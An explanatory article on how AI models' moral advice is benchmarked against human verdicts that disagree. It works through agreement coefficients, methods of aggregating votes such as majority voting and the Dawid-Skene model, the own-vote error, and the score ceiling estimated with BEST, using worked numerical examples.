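# Benchmarking AI moral advice when the human judges disagree

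## What is measured when an AI's moral advice is compared with human verdicts

A benchmark of moral advice tests AI systems, mostly the large language models behind chatbots, on written accounts of everyday conflicts. It scores a model by how closely its verdicts match the ones people gave on the same accounts. Researchers use people's verdicts because these conflicts have no answer key. But people disagree, sometimes splitting almost evenly, so a model's score depends on how divided the people were as well as on how the model answered.

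Much of the material comes from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Strangers reply with one of five labels: the poster is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) turned some 32,000 of these posts into a dataset with about 625,000 verdicts, a median of eight per story. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the dataset, presents it as a tool for descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. A high score on such data does not settle how one should act, which is the subject of prescriptive ethics.

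Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, give the example of a thread about an exchange of insults. A friend called the poster a twig, and the poster called the friend fat in return, then asked whether that was wrong. One commenter leaned towards blaming the poster because the comeback was a bit harsh, but granted that the friend shouldn't have started it. Another saw no fault and wondered how people would vote if the roles were switched. Chen and colleagues merged the labels into two verdicts, dropped the requests for more information, and counted 54% for "at fault" and 46% for "not at fault".

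The post is the dilemma, and each commenter who gives a verdict is a judge. The judges whose verdicts the researcher uses make up the panel. The researcher derives a reference from the panel's verdicts, which is the answer or distribution of answers used to score the model. Most studies use the majority verdict, though some, such as *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), keep the whole distribution. The model then reads the post and gives its own verdict, such as "at fault" or "not at fault". Under a majority reference, the model earns one point if its verdict matches the majority's and none if it doesn't, and its score is the share of dilemmas on which it matched.

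When only the majority verdict counts as correct, a model that sides with 46% of the judges gets the same zero as a model that sides with none of them. In a *Scruples* post about shutting the door on a salesperson, all seven votes went against the salesperson, and a model that blamed the poster would also lose one point.

### Agreement coefficients

The plainest measure of how far judges agree is pairwise agreement: the chance that two judges drawn at random give the same verdict on a dilemma. On the twig post both say "at fault" with probability 0.54 × 0.54 and both say "not at fault" with probability 0.46 × 0.46, which adds up to 0.50. That is what coin tosses would produce. With only two verdicts on offer, then, an agreement of 0.50 means very little, and statisticians usually correct for chance with a coefficient called kappa:

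kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 when judges always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and below 0 when they agree less often than that. A reader can calculate kappa by hand for an invented case with two judges and ten dilemmas.

| | Judge B: at fault | Judge B: not at fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: at fault | 4 | 2 | 6 |
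| Judge A: not at fault | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The judges agree on 4 + 3 = 7 dilemmas, so observed agreement is 0.70. Judge A says "at fault" 60% of the time and judge B 50% of the time. If they ignored the stories and gave verdicts at random at those same rates, they would agree with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

This version is Cohen's kappa, which applies to two named judges and uses each one's own habits. Fleiss' kappa handles larger panels by pooling everybody's verdicts before working out the expected agreement. (Strictly, as Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, point out, it generalises an older coefficient, Scott's pi, and not Cohen's.) In the table 11 of the 20 verdicts are "at fault", so expected agreement becomes 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 and the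 coefficient drops to 0.39. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha also adjusts for the small number of verdicts, and is 0.42 here. With more data, the difference between Fleiss' kappa and alpha nearly disappears. In simulations by Zapf and colleagues, the true values of the two coefficients differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

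Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha differ in how they handle missing verdicts. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of verdicts on every dilemma, so the analyst has to discard incomplete ones. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half the ratings at random, Fleiss' kappa came out about a quarter too low, while alpha stayed within 1% of the true value. Forum data have many such gaps, since hardly any two posts draw the same commenters. Fleiss' kappa also treats the judges as a random sample from a larger population, according to the guide *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. That assumption may not hold for people who choose to comment on a Reddit post.

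### A worked example with 100 dilemmas

Real datasets mix easy dilemmas with hard ones. An artificial set of 100 dilemmas, each with two possible verdicts, makes the arithmetic easier to see. On 50 clear dilemmas, 90% of people give one verdict and 10% give the other. On the other 50, people are split 60% to 40%.

On a clear dilemma, two randomly chosen judges agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. On a split one, they agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from coin tosses, even though the majority is a fairly comfortable 60%. Averaged over all 100 dilemmas, pairwise agreement is 0.67.

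Kappa also depends on which way the majorities fall. If "at fault" wins on half the clear dilemmas and half the split ones, each verdict makes up half of the total, expected agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.67 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.34. If "not at fault" wins every time, people disagree exactly as much as before, but three quarters of all verdicts are "not at fault", expected agreement rises to 0.625, and kappa falls to 0.12. This is why Zapf and colleagues warn against comparing kappas across studies and against fixed cut-offs, such as the convention that anything above 0.6 is "substantial" agreement. The forum does lean towards "not at fault". In the large collection of verdicts that Chen and colleagues drew on, 59% cleared the poster and 36% blamed them.

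The 0.67 depends just as much on the mix of split and clear dilemmas. With 80 split dilemmas and 20 clear ones, the same people would agree only 58% of the time. Researchers choose this mix. Chen and colleagues wanted divisive material, so they took 105 of their 135 dilemmas from posts where the minority view had at least 30% of the verdicts.

Still, the 50/50 mix is close to some measured figures. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, had three annotators judge 100 dilemmas adapted from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday quandaries with two possible actions each. In one, a teacher who sees a colleague and close friend bullying students must either report it or stay silent. Pairs of annotators agreed on which action to take in 65% to 69% of the dilemmas. Fleiss' kappa was 0.32 when they had read only the story and 0.36 once they had also read the consequences of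 each action.

The same three people also marked which action would be better for the person described, here the bullying friend, leaving the ethics aside. Fleiss' kappa on that question was 0.92. This is probably the most informative number in the study, because it makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for their disagreement about the ethics. Annotators who skimmed the stories or clicked at random would also have disagreed about which action benefits the person. These three evidently understood the situations in much the same way but disagreed about what one ought to do.

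Three annotators are very few, and other groups agree less. In *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026), each of 1,834 questions about Indonesian values received five verdicts from a pool of 185 Indonesian participants, and Fleiss' kappa was between 0.17 and 0.19. The lower agreement may be due to the people, the questions or how evenly the answers were distributed, and kappa alone cannot distinguish between these.

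### Three sources of disagreement

Two judges may disagree because one made a mistake, or has no settled view and might answer differently tomorrow. They may also disagree because each filled in a detail missing from the story differently. Or they may weigh things differently, or one may be harsher, and those disagreements would persist however often the judges were asked. A single round of verdicts can't distinguish these causes, but asking the same people again can distinguish some of them.

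Inconsistency within a judge is the easiest to detect. In the control group of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants judged a dilemma, selected the topic it dealt with and then judged it again with no new information. Of 1,070 verdicts, 34 changed, or 3.2%. That is surely a low estimate, since people remember what they answered a few minutes ago. (Among participants who saw how Reddit users had split, with no arguments attached, 8.9% of verdicts changed. Forum commenters, who can read one another, are exposed to the same kind of pull.)

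People change their answers more often when a question is repeated after a longer gap. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They shuffled the layout each time to make repeats harder to recognise. Their larger study, with 52 participants in the analysis, reports how everyone's answers split alongside each person's stability, meaning how often that person made their own more frequent choice.

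| Comparison | Split across all answers | Average stability of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Three clear comparisons | 99/1 or more lopsided | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Contested | 72/28 | 87.9% |
| Contested | 63/37 | 85.8% |
| Contested | 53/47 | 86.4% |

In the bottom row, participants made their more frequent choice 86% of the time. If they had no leanings and chose at random, that figure would be about 60% over ten to twenty repeats. The average and spread of these stabilities suggest that two answers by the same person matched about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for two answers by different people. Roughly three fifths of the variation on that comparison therefore came from differences between people's leanings, and two fifths from individuals changing their answers.

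Much of the wavering may reflect indecision rather than slips. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, which looks more like being torn than like inattention. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up with 404 participants over three to five sessions, found that people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the two patients' advantages were evenly matched. One limit of the method is that researchers can't tell from the choices alone whether someone who answers differently in the fourth session is tired or has thought it over and changed their mind.

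Missing facts are harder to detect. On the forum, a judge can ask for more information instead of giving a verdict, but such requests make up only 4.5% of the verdicts in the collection behind the Chen study and 2.1% in a sample from Lourie and colleagues. More judges probably need information than ask for it. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants gave a view on a pair of kidney patients and then said that further information could change it.

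Repeating the question doesn't show whether judges differ in their values or in the facts they assume. A judge who assumes each time that the friend's "twig" was a joke will give the same verdict each time, and will look like someone with different values. Supplying the missing fact and asking again can help separate the two. Shafiei and colleagues did something close to this when they had annotators read the consequences of each action, and kappa rose only from 0.32 to 0.36. But the annotators learned what happened afterward, not the backstory, so this is weak evidence that facts matter little.

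Judges who are consistent with themselves and have the same facts can still disagree, and these differences are stable. *(De)Noise* (2024) collects evidence that moral views correlate with politics, gender, education and life experience, none of which changes between sessions. Some judges are more severe overall and say "at fault" more often, while others have different values and are harsher on some dilemmas and milder on others, such as being strict about money and lenient about rudeness. Distinguishing severity from different values requires each judge to rate many dilemmas. Psychologists who study first impressions already make this distinction. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* divides the variance in ratings into a part that raters share, a part for each rater's general level, a part for each rater's particular tastes, and a remainder.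 Separating the last two requires raters to rate the same items more than once.

Moral benchmarks could borrow the design, but language researchers very rarely ask annotators to judge the same item twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported whether annotators agreed with themselves over time. So for most moral datasets, nobody knows how much of the disagreement would remain if researchers asked the same annotators again.

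Suppose a model takes the 100-dilemma test and matches the reference on 75 dilemmas. That looks poor against a perfect score, but better than human against the 67% rate at which two people agree with each other. However, the 75% measures a model's agreement with a reference, while the 67% measures one person's agreement with another. A person scored against the same reference might match it on 65, 75 or 85 dilemmas, so these figures don't show whether the model is below, at or above human level.

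## How a reference answer is built from judges who disagree

Whether 75 matches out of 100 is a good score depends partly on how the researcher built the reference answers. The same verdicts can produce quite different reference answers, because every method of combining them discards some information.

Benchmarks usually use the judges' majority vote as the reference answer. This discards the size of the majority, as the twig and salesperson posts showed. A small panel's majority can also differ from the population majority, the verdict most people would give. In the 100-dilemma example, a panel of three matches the population majority on 97% of the clear dilemmas but only 65% of the split ones, which limits the expected score of even the best model.

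When judges answer on a scale, researchers often take the mean rating. The mean keeps some information about degree but hides how the ratings were spread. On a scale from 1 to 7, a mean of 4 may come from judges who all chose 4 or from a group split evenly between 1 and 7.

Researchers who look for moral content in texts often use a more inclusive rule, counting a text as expressing a value if at least one annotator flagged it. This keeps faint signals that most annotators miss, but it ignores the annotators who found nothing. It also produces more positive answers as the panel grows. If each annotator independently has a 10% chance of flagging a text, the chance of at least one flag is 27% with three annotators and 47% with six.

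Another option is adjudication, where an additional person, usually an expert, gives a verdict that replaces the panel's on disputed items. If two judges disagree and a third person from the same population decides, the result is a majority of three. Adjudication improves on a majority vote only if the adjudicator knows more than the panel, and on moral dilemmas it isn't obvious who does.

On Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole, readers write comments and vote on them, and the forum labels each post with the verdict in the top-voted comment. This method includes many more people, but it discards every other comment, and readers may upvote a comment more for a good joke or a well-put argument than for its verdict.

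### Weighting judges by their estimated reliability

A plain vote count treats every judge as equally reliable. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of the field, describes the move from majority voting to statistical models of annotators' errors as a milestone. The best known of these models comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate how often each observer made errors in patient records, even when nobody knew the right answer. This can work because someone who keeps disagreeing with otherwise consistent colleagues is probably the one making mistakes.

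Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the assumptions. Each item has one true category, which nobody observes. Each category has a prevalence, the share of items that belong to it. Each judge has an error table, which gives the probability of every possible verdict for every true category. With two verdicts, the table records how often the judge says "at fault" when that is the true answer, and how often when it isn't. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

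1. Start with a provisional answer for every dilemma, such as the share of judges who said "at fault".
2. Treat these answers as true, and count how often each judge gave each verdict in each category. This yields the error tables and the prevalences.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the answers. For each possible answer, multiply its prevalence by the probability that each judge would give the verdict they actually gave, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
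4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The procedure is called expectation-maximisation, or EM, and Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure".

Suppose the model estimates that judge A is right 90% of the time and judges B and C 60% of the time, and that both answers are equally common. A says "at fault", while B and C say "not at fault". Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072 for "at fault" and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for "not at fault". Once these are rescaled to sum to 1, "at fault" has a probability of 0.80, although it lost the vote two to one. As *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out, a fitted model of this kind is a weighted voting rule. Here A's vote weighs more than five votes from judges like B and C.

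According to Pullin and colleagues, EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are hardly plausible for a human judge. A judge with an estimated error rate of zero can rule out an answer alone. Pullin and colleagues prefer to start from a mild assumption about accuracy, equivalent to adding about eight imaginary verdicts, 60% of them correct. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) warns that separate error tables for every judge can overfit, and proposes simpler variants. Overfitting would be a serious problem with forum data, because the commenters change from post to post and nobody can estimate an error table for a person who appears only once.

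A more basic problem for ethics is that the method assumes each dilemma has one true answer, so it treats dissenting judges as mistaken. Pullin and colleagues say that they aim to estimate the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined", but a dilemma that splits people 60 to 40 may not have a well-defined true class. Suppose that on many dilemmas 60% of the judges consistently put honesty above kindness, and 40% do the reverse. The 40% will keep departing from the provisional answer, so the procedure will assign them high error rates and give their verdicts less weight in the next round. The final reference could then assign near-certainty to one answer on dilemmas that deeply divide people.

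### The own-vote error

Researchers often want to know how a person would score on the same test, and the people available are usually the panel members. But a panel member's own vote helped create the majority, which raises their score considerably.

In the 100-dilemma example, a member of a three-person panel disagrees with the majority only when the other two both give the opposite verdict. If a share *p* of people hold the popular view, this happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 on a clear dilemma and 0.24 on a split one. The member therefore matches the majority 91% of the time on clear dilemmas and 76% on split ones, or 83.5% overall.

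On a clear dilemma, the panel's majority gives the popular verdict with probability 0.972, and an equally good judge from outside the panel gives it with probability 0.9. They match if both give the popular verdict or both give the unpopular one, so the probability of a match is 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 0.878. On a split dilemma, it is 0.6 × 0.648 + 0.4 × 0.352 = 0.530.

| | Clear dilemmas | Split dilemmas | All 100 |
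|---|---|---|---|
| Panel member, own vote included | 0.910 | 0.760 | 0.835 |
| Equally good outside judge | 0.878 | 0.530 | 0.704 |

Most of the difference comes from the split dilemmas, where one vote often decides the reference answer. A model that matches 75 of the 100 reference answers would look worse than the panel members, even though it does better than a judge who, like the model, was not on the panel. Larger panels reduce this error, but slowly. With five judges, a member still gets 0.80 and an outsider 0.71.

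The standard remedy is leave-one-out scoring, in which the researcher scores each judge against a reference built only from the other judges' verdicts.

This removes the own-vote error but creates new difficulties, starting with ties. When one of three judges is left out, the other two disagree on 33 of the 100 dilemmas, leaving no majority. If the researcher drops those dilemmas, the left-out judge scores 0.75, mainly because many of the hard ones are gone. If the researcher breaks the ties by coin toss, the score is 0.67. This eight-point difference is as large as many reported differences between models and people, so researchers need to treat ties the same way for both.

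Each judge is also scored against a slightly different reference. An eccentric judge's reference comes entirely from more typical colleagues, while the colleagues' references include the eccentric judge's votes. A model scored against all three judges has a better reference than a person scored against two. Here, that would put the model about three points ahead (0.70 against 0.67 when coin tosses break ties) even if it were no better than the person.

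### How the rule changes the result in moral-value annotation

Three papers from 2025 show how much these choices can matter. All three use moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). Annotators read a short text and mark which of the five it expresses. Combining their answers poses the same problem as combining judgments of a dilemma, though the task is different because annotators don't decide who was right.

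Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, compared language models with the annotators of a collection of 17,886 Reddit comments. They first removed much of the disagreement. They dropped the comments on French politics because annotators agreed too little, and comments that some annotators had called non-moral while others had found a moral value in them. They also dropped comments with only one annotator or with unsure annotators, which left 5,594. They compared the models with people using the comments about everyday life, six annotators and leave-one-out scoring.

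OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher than the average annotator, with an F1 score of 0.66 against 0.59. F1 combines precision, the share of a judge's flags that match the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's flags that the judge also raised. GPT-4 scored slightly lower than the best annotator for each value, with 0.69 against 0.71.

The way ties were counted probably helped GPT-4. Bulla and colleagues counted a value as present if at least half of the remaining annotators had marked it. When a comment had three annotators, two remained, so one flag was enough. In that case their majority rule is really the inclusive rule, which favours anyone who flags freely. GPT-4 did flag freely. In the comparison with the best annotators, its recall was 0.84 and its precision 0.63, while the annotators' were 0.71 and 0.73.

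Their study also shows how much the test can vary from judge to judge. The annotators had covered different comments, so there were six versions of the test. When the task was to detect any moral content, GPT-4 had an F1 between 0.89 and 0.94 on five versions and 0.20 on the sixth. The annotator for the sixth had mostly labelled comments without moral content, so there were few positive cases to find and each false positive lowered the F1 sharply.

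In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) argued that this design's strict majority rule had kept the less ambiguous cases and excluded nuanced moral content, and that its leave-one-out ranking of annotators was not statistically robust. The first objection fits the removal of disputed comments better than the voting rule, given how ties worked. Skorski and Landowska instead applied a version of Dawid and Skene's model to three collections with more than 250,000 annotations in total.

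| Collection | Texts | Annotations | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33,686 | 128,454 | 23, trained |
| News passages | 54,867 | 73,001 | 654, crowdsourced |
| Reddit comments | 17,885 | 61,226 | 6, trained |

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all leading models at the time, and ranked them among the annotators by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rate on texts that express a value and the success rate on texts that don't. The models typically ranked in the top quarter, with some exceptions, especially on whether a text had any moral content at all. On that question, DeepSeek and Llama were each at the 14th percentile for the Reddit comments, which is last place in a ranking of six annotators and one model.

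The models and people differed more in the types of error they made than in their ranks. Averaged over the five values, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content in the reference, while people missed 52.7%. The models raised false alarms on 16.1% of the texts without the value, while people did so on 10.1%. Skorski and Landowska conclude that people systematically under-detect moral signals.

A reference made largely from people's answers can imply that those same people miss half of the values present, because it gives a flag more weight than a blank. With the average human error rates above, a flag multiplies the odds that the value is present by 4.7, while a blank multiplies them by 0.59. One flag and two blanks together still raise the odds by a factor of 1.6, whereas a majority vote would have counted the value as absent. The model can't distinguish annotators who missed something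 from those who had a higher threshold for calling a text moral, since it treats both as errors.

The own-vote error also occurs here. Skorski and Landowska fitted the statistical model separately for each language model and included the language model as an additional annotator, so its labels helped to determine the reference. People's labels did too, so the comparison is less lopsided than it sounds. But the news passages had only 1.3 human annotations each on average, so a language model that labeled every passage must have strongly influenced the reference. The three language models had some of their best ranks on this collection, up to the 98th percentile for care.

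Skorski and Landowska asked an outside expert to check some posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and the expert mostly sided with the models. In one published example, a commenter asks whether Macron should get rid of the "Algerian dictator". No annotator had marked a value, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority. The expert reviewed only posts where the models had flagged more than the annotators, so this adjudication could not have revealed what the models overlooked.

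The same two researchers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion earlier that year, in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025). There they used the inclusive rule, and found that language models under-detect moral content. Claude Sonnet 4 appears in both papers with the same Reddit collection:

| Value | Missed, one flag suffices | Missed, weighted annotators | False alarms, one flag suffices | False alarms, weighted annotators |
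|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 32% | 5% | 19% | 15% |
| Fairness | 49% | 12% | 20% | 27% |
| Loyalty | 54% | 9% | 10% | 20% |
| Authority | 57% | 17% | 14% | 17% |
| Sanctity | 70% | 8% | 6% | 10% |

Under the inclusive rule, the model must find every value that any annotator flagged, including those no other annotator would flag. Some of the gap may come from different instructions to the model, and some from including Claude's own labels in the weighted reference. The instructions probably don't explain most of it, though, since better prompts raised F1 by at most 0.08 in the earlier paper. Someone who read only one of the papers would form a confident view of how well Claude recognises moral language, but it would be quite different from the view of someone who read only the other.

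### Judges who are not independent, or who choose themselves

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends the assumption for crowd workers, who generally don't know one another and work far apart. The assumption is much harder to defend for a forum where people read existing comments before adding their own, and it is also doubtful for language models, which share much of their training data. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), a study of programmers' code comments, still applied the model to just two language-model annotators and assumed they were independent, though it used 400 human labels as a starting point.

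When judges' answers are not independent, their agreement can make a reference answer look more certain than it is. If five independent judges, each right 60% of the time, all say "at fault", the probability that they are correct is 88% (with both answers equally likely beforehand). If four of them merely followed the first, the probability is still 60%. Condorcet's theorem, the classic argument for trusting large majorities, assumes the judges are independent for the same reason. Weighting judges by their estimated reliability can make the problem worse, because it infers accuracy from agreement and so can give more weight to judges who copy one another.

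Self-selection causes a different error, which more votes can't correct. Suppose that 60% of people would clear a poster and 40% would blame them, but those who blame are twice as likely to comment. "At fault" then leads by 57% to 43% among the comments, and collecting more of them would only make the wrong answer look more certain. On a clear dilemma, where 90% of people agree, the minority would have to be more than nine times as likely to comment to reverse the result, so self-selection mostly changes the verdict on dilemmas where people are already divided.

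Averaging can also give the most influence to the least reliable source. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled the judgments of four language models, not people, on 42,501 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. Each model rated how acceptable the poster's behaviour was from 0 to 1, under five headings such as justice and virtue. The researchers then added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, averaged the ratings of all five models, and counted behaviour as acceptable if the mean was above 0.5.

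The random answerer agreed with this collective verdict better than any real model did. Its F1 was between 72 and 81 out of 100, depending on the heading, compared with 58 to 75 for the best real model under each heading. This happened because the real models gave middling scores, typically between 0.3 and 0.7. Each source contributes a fifth of the mean, so the mean is 0.2 higher when the random answer is 1 than when it is 0. Whenever the four real models averaged between 0.375 and 0.625, the random answer alone decided the verdict. A panel of people has the same weakness if one judge uses only the ends of the scale and the others stay near the middle.

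Yuan and colleagues also tried weighting each source by an estimate of how informative its scores are, a method in the tradition of Dawid and Skene. The random answerer's F1 fell to between 42 and 56, while the real models' scores hardly changed. The random answerer had done well under plain averaging because its own answers were part of the mean used as the reference, an extreme case of the own-vote error. It would have done no better than chance against the mean of the four real models alone.

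## The highest score a noisy reference allows

A model that always gave the verdict most people would give would still lose points against a panel of three judges. In the 100-dilemma example, the panel's majority gives the popular verdict with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972 on a clear dilemma and 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648 on a split one. The model would therefore match 81 of the 100 reference answers on average.

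Giving the unpopular verdict on a split dilemma succeeds with probability 0.352, and choosing at random between the two verdicts succeeds with a probability between that and the popular verdict's. So 0.81 is the ceiling, the highest expected score any model could reach against this reference. To beat it, a model would need luck or information about how these three people voted. A language model might have that information if its training data included the original forum thread.

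| Judges on the panel | Clear dilemmas | Split dilemmas | Ceiling over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.648 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.683 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.733 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.92 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.99 |

Going from three judges to five raises the ceiling by less than three points. Nearly all the gain from larger panels comes from the split dilemmas, where the ceiling rises slowly as the panel grows. If a dilemma divides people exactly in half, its ceiling stays at 0.5 however many judges vote.

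The model that matched 75 reference answers is therefore 6 points below the ceiling and about 5 points above an equally placed outside judge, who would match 70. But the ceiling is an average over many possible panels. With 100 dilemmas, the ideal model's score has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. It would score 75 or less about 6% of the time and 85 or more about 16%, so a single score slightly above the ceiling isn't a sign that something went wrong.

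### Estimating the ceiling from the votes

In a real dataset, nobody knows the population shares, which are 90% and 60% in this example. Estimating them directly from the vote shares doesn't work well, because a few votes usually look more lopsided than the population. On the split dilemmas, only 60% of people share the popular view, but three judges are unanimous 28% of the time, and the panel's majority holds 76% of the votes on average. Over all 100 dilemmas, the average majority share is 83.5% in the panel and 75% in the population.

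Lourie and colleagues introduced a better method together with the *Scruples* corpus. They call it BEST, for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus. It estimates the score of an oracle, an imaginary classifier that has the exact share of people who would choose each label for every post, but not the votes that the researchers happened to collect. The statistical model behind it has two lines:

p_i ~ Dirichlet(α)

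Y_i ~ Multinomial(p_i, N_i)

Here p_i holds the true shares for post i, N_i is the number of votes on it, and Y_i holds the vote counts. The Dirichlet distribution describes how the true shares vary from post to post. Its parameters α work like imaginary votes added to the real ones, and the analyst chooses the values that make all the vote counts together most probable. If most posts drew lopsided votes, the fitted distribution will give lopsided shares more probability on every post.

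Once α is fixed, the plausible shares for a post follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α + Y_i. The analyst draws one set of shares for each post, takes the label with the largest share as the oracle's answer, and scores these answers against the actual reference. The estimate is the average score over 2,000 to 10,000 repetitions.

The 100-dilemma example is simple enough to check by hand. With three judges, about half the panels are unanimous and half vote two to one. If "at fault" is the popular verdict half the time, the best fit is very close to α = (1, 1), which treats every split of opinion as equally likely beforehand. The probability that most people agree with the panel is then 0.94 after a unanimous vote and 0.69 after a two-to-one vote. The average is 0.81, which matches the true ceiling. This is reassuring because the true shares in the example take only two sizes and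 look nothing like a Dirichlet distribution.

Lourie and colleagues tested the estimator more thoroughly on simulated data, where they could compute the oracle's true score. For accuracy, the estimate was off by 0.1% when the simulation imitated *Scruples*, and by 1.1% when every item had only three votes or when the true shares came from a mixture of Dirichlet distributions. The largest error for any metric was 3.1%. A web page from the Allen Institute for AI, *What's the BEST performance on your data?*, calculates the estimate from any table of vote counts. In one of its examples, a dataset with one 3–1 vote and one 4–0 vote has an estimated best accuracy of 0.89. In another, a dataset with one 3–2 vote and one 5–0 vote has an estimate of 0.76, even though each item has one more vote.

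The published values for *Scruples* are now mainly of historical interest. Lourie and colleagues trained and tested language models from 2018 and 2019 on the forum posts and on a companion set of 10,000 pairs of actions. For each pair, five crowd workers said which action was less ethical. For one pair, all five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

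| | Posts: F1 | Posts: cross-entropy | Action pairs: F1 | Action pairs: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline that ignores the text | 0.16 | 1.61 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa, trained on all the votes | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Human | 0.49 | – | 0.80 | – |
| BEST | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

F1 here is averaged over the labels, so on the posts the rare "needs more information" counts as much as the common "other person is wrong". Cross-entropy compares a predicted distribution with the actual votes, and lower is better, so in those columns BEST estimates the lowest achievable score. RoBERTa, a leading model of the time, was close to the human score on the action pairs but far below it on the posts, where the human score was 22 points below the estimated ceiling. Lourie and colleagues call human performance "misleadingly low" as a target on ambiguous tasks.

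The real action pairs are much like the invented 100-dilemma set. With five judges, accuracy on the invented set has a ceiling of 0.84, and cross-entropy has a floor of 0.50.

BEST assumes that people vote independently and that the number of votes on a post is unrelated to how opinion splits. Neither assumption is safe on a forum, even though Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the post and the website places other people's comments below the reply box. If early comments sway later ones, the votes will be more lopsided than people's independent opinions. The estimated ceiling will then be too high, because it assumes an oracle that can foresee which way each thread went, even where nothing in the story decided it. The simulations didn't test this because all their votes were independent.

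### The ceiling for ratings

When judges rate dilemmas on a scale, researchers usually correlate the model's ratings with the judges' mean ratings. In the standard theory, each rating is the dilemma's true score plus an error, and the true score is the average rating the whole population would give. Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that reflects differences between dilemmas. If the errors are independent, the reliability of a single judge is also the expected correlation between two judges' ratings.

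The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out what noise does to correlations. His attenuation formula, as *A standard for test reliability in group research* states it, is:

observed correlation = correlation of the true scores × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

An ideal model's true scores have a correlation of 1 with the reference's true scores. If the model also gives the same rating every time, its reliability is 1, and its observed correlation with the reference is the square root of the reference's reliability.

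Averaging over more judges makes the reference more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula shows by how much. If one judge has reliability r, the mean of k judges has reliability

R_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If two judges' ratings correlate at 0.3, a single judge has a reliability of 0.3, and the mean of ten judges has a reliability of 3 / 3.7 = 0.81. The ideal model then correlates √0.81 = 0.90 with that mean. A typical judge, scored against the mean of the other nine (reliability 2.7 / 3.4 = 0.79), has an expected correlation of only √(0.3 × 0.79) = 0.49.

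| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Ideal model with the mean of ten judges | 0.90 |
| Mean of ten other judges with the mean of ten judges | 0.81 |
| Ideal model with one judge | 0.55 |
| Typical judge with the mean of the other nine | 0.49 |
| One judge with another | 0.30 |

A model can score well above 0.49 and still be far below 0.90. If it correlates 0.60 with the ten-judge mean, it clearly beats the typical judge, and a paper could truthfully report that the model exceeds human performance. But its correlation with the true scores is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67, so it accounts for less than half of the variance in those scores.

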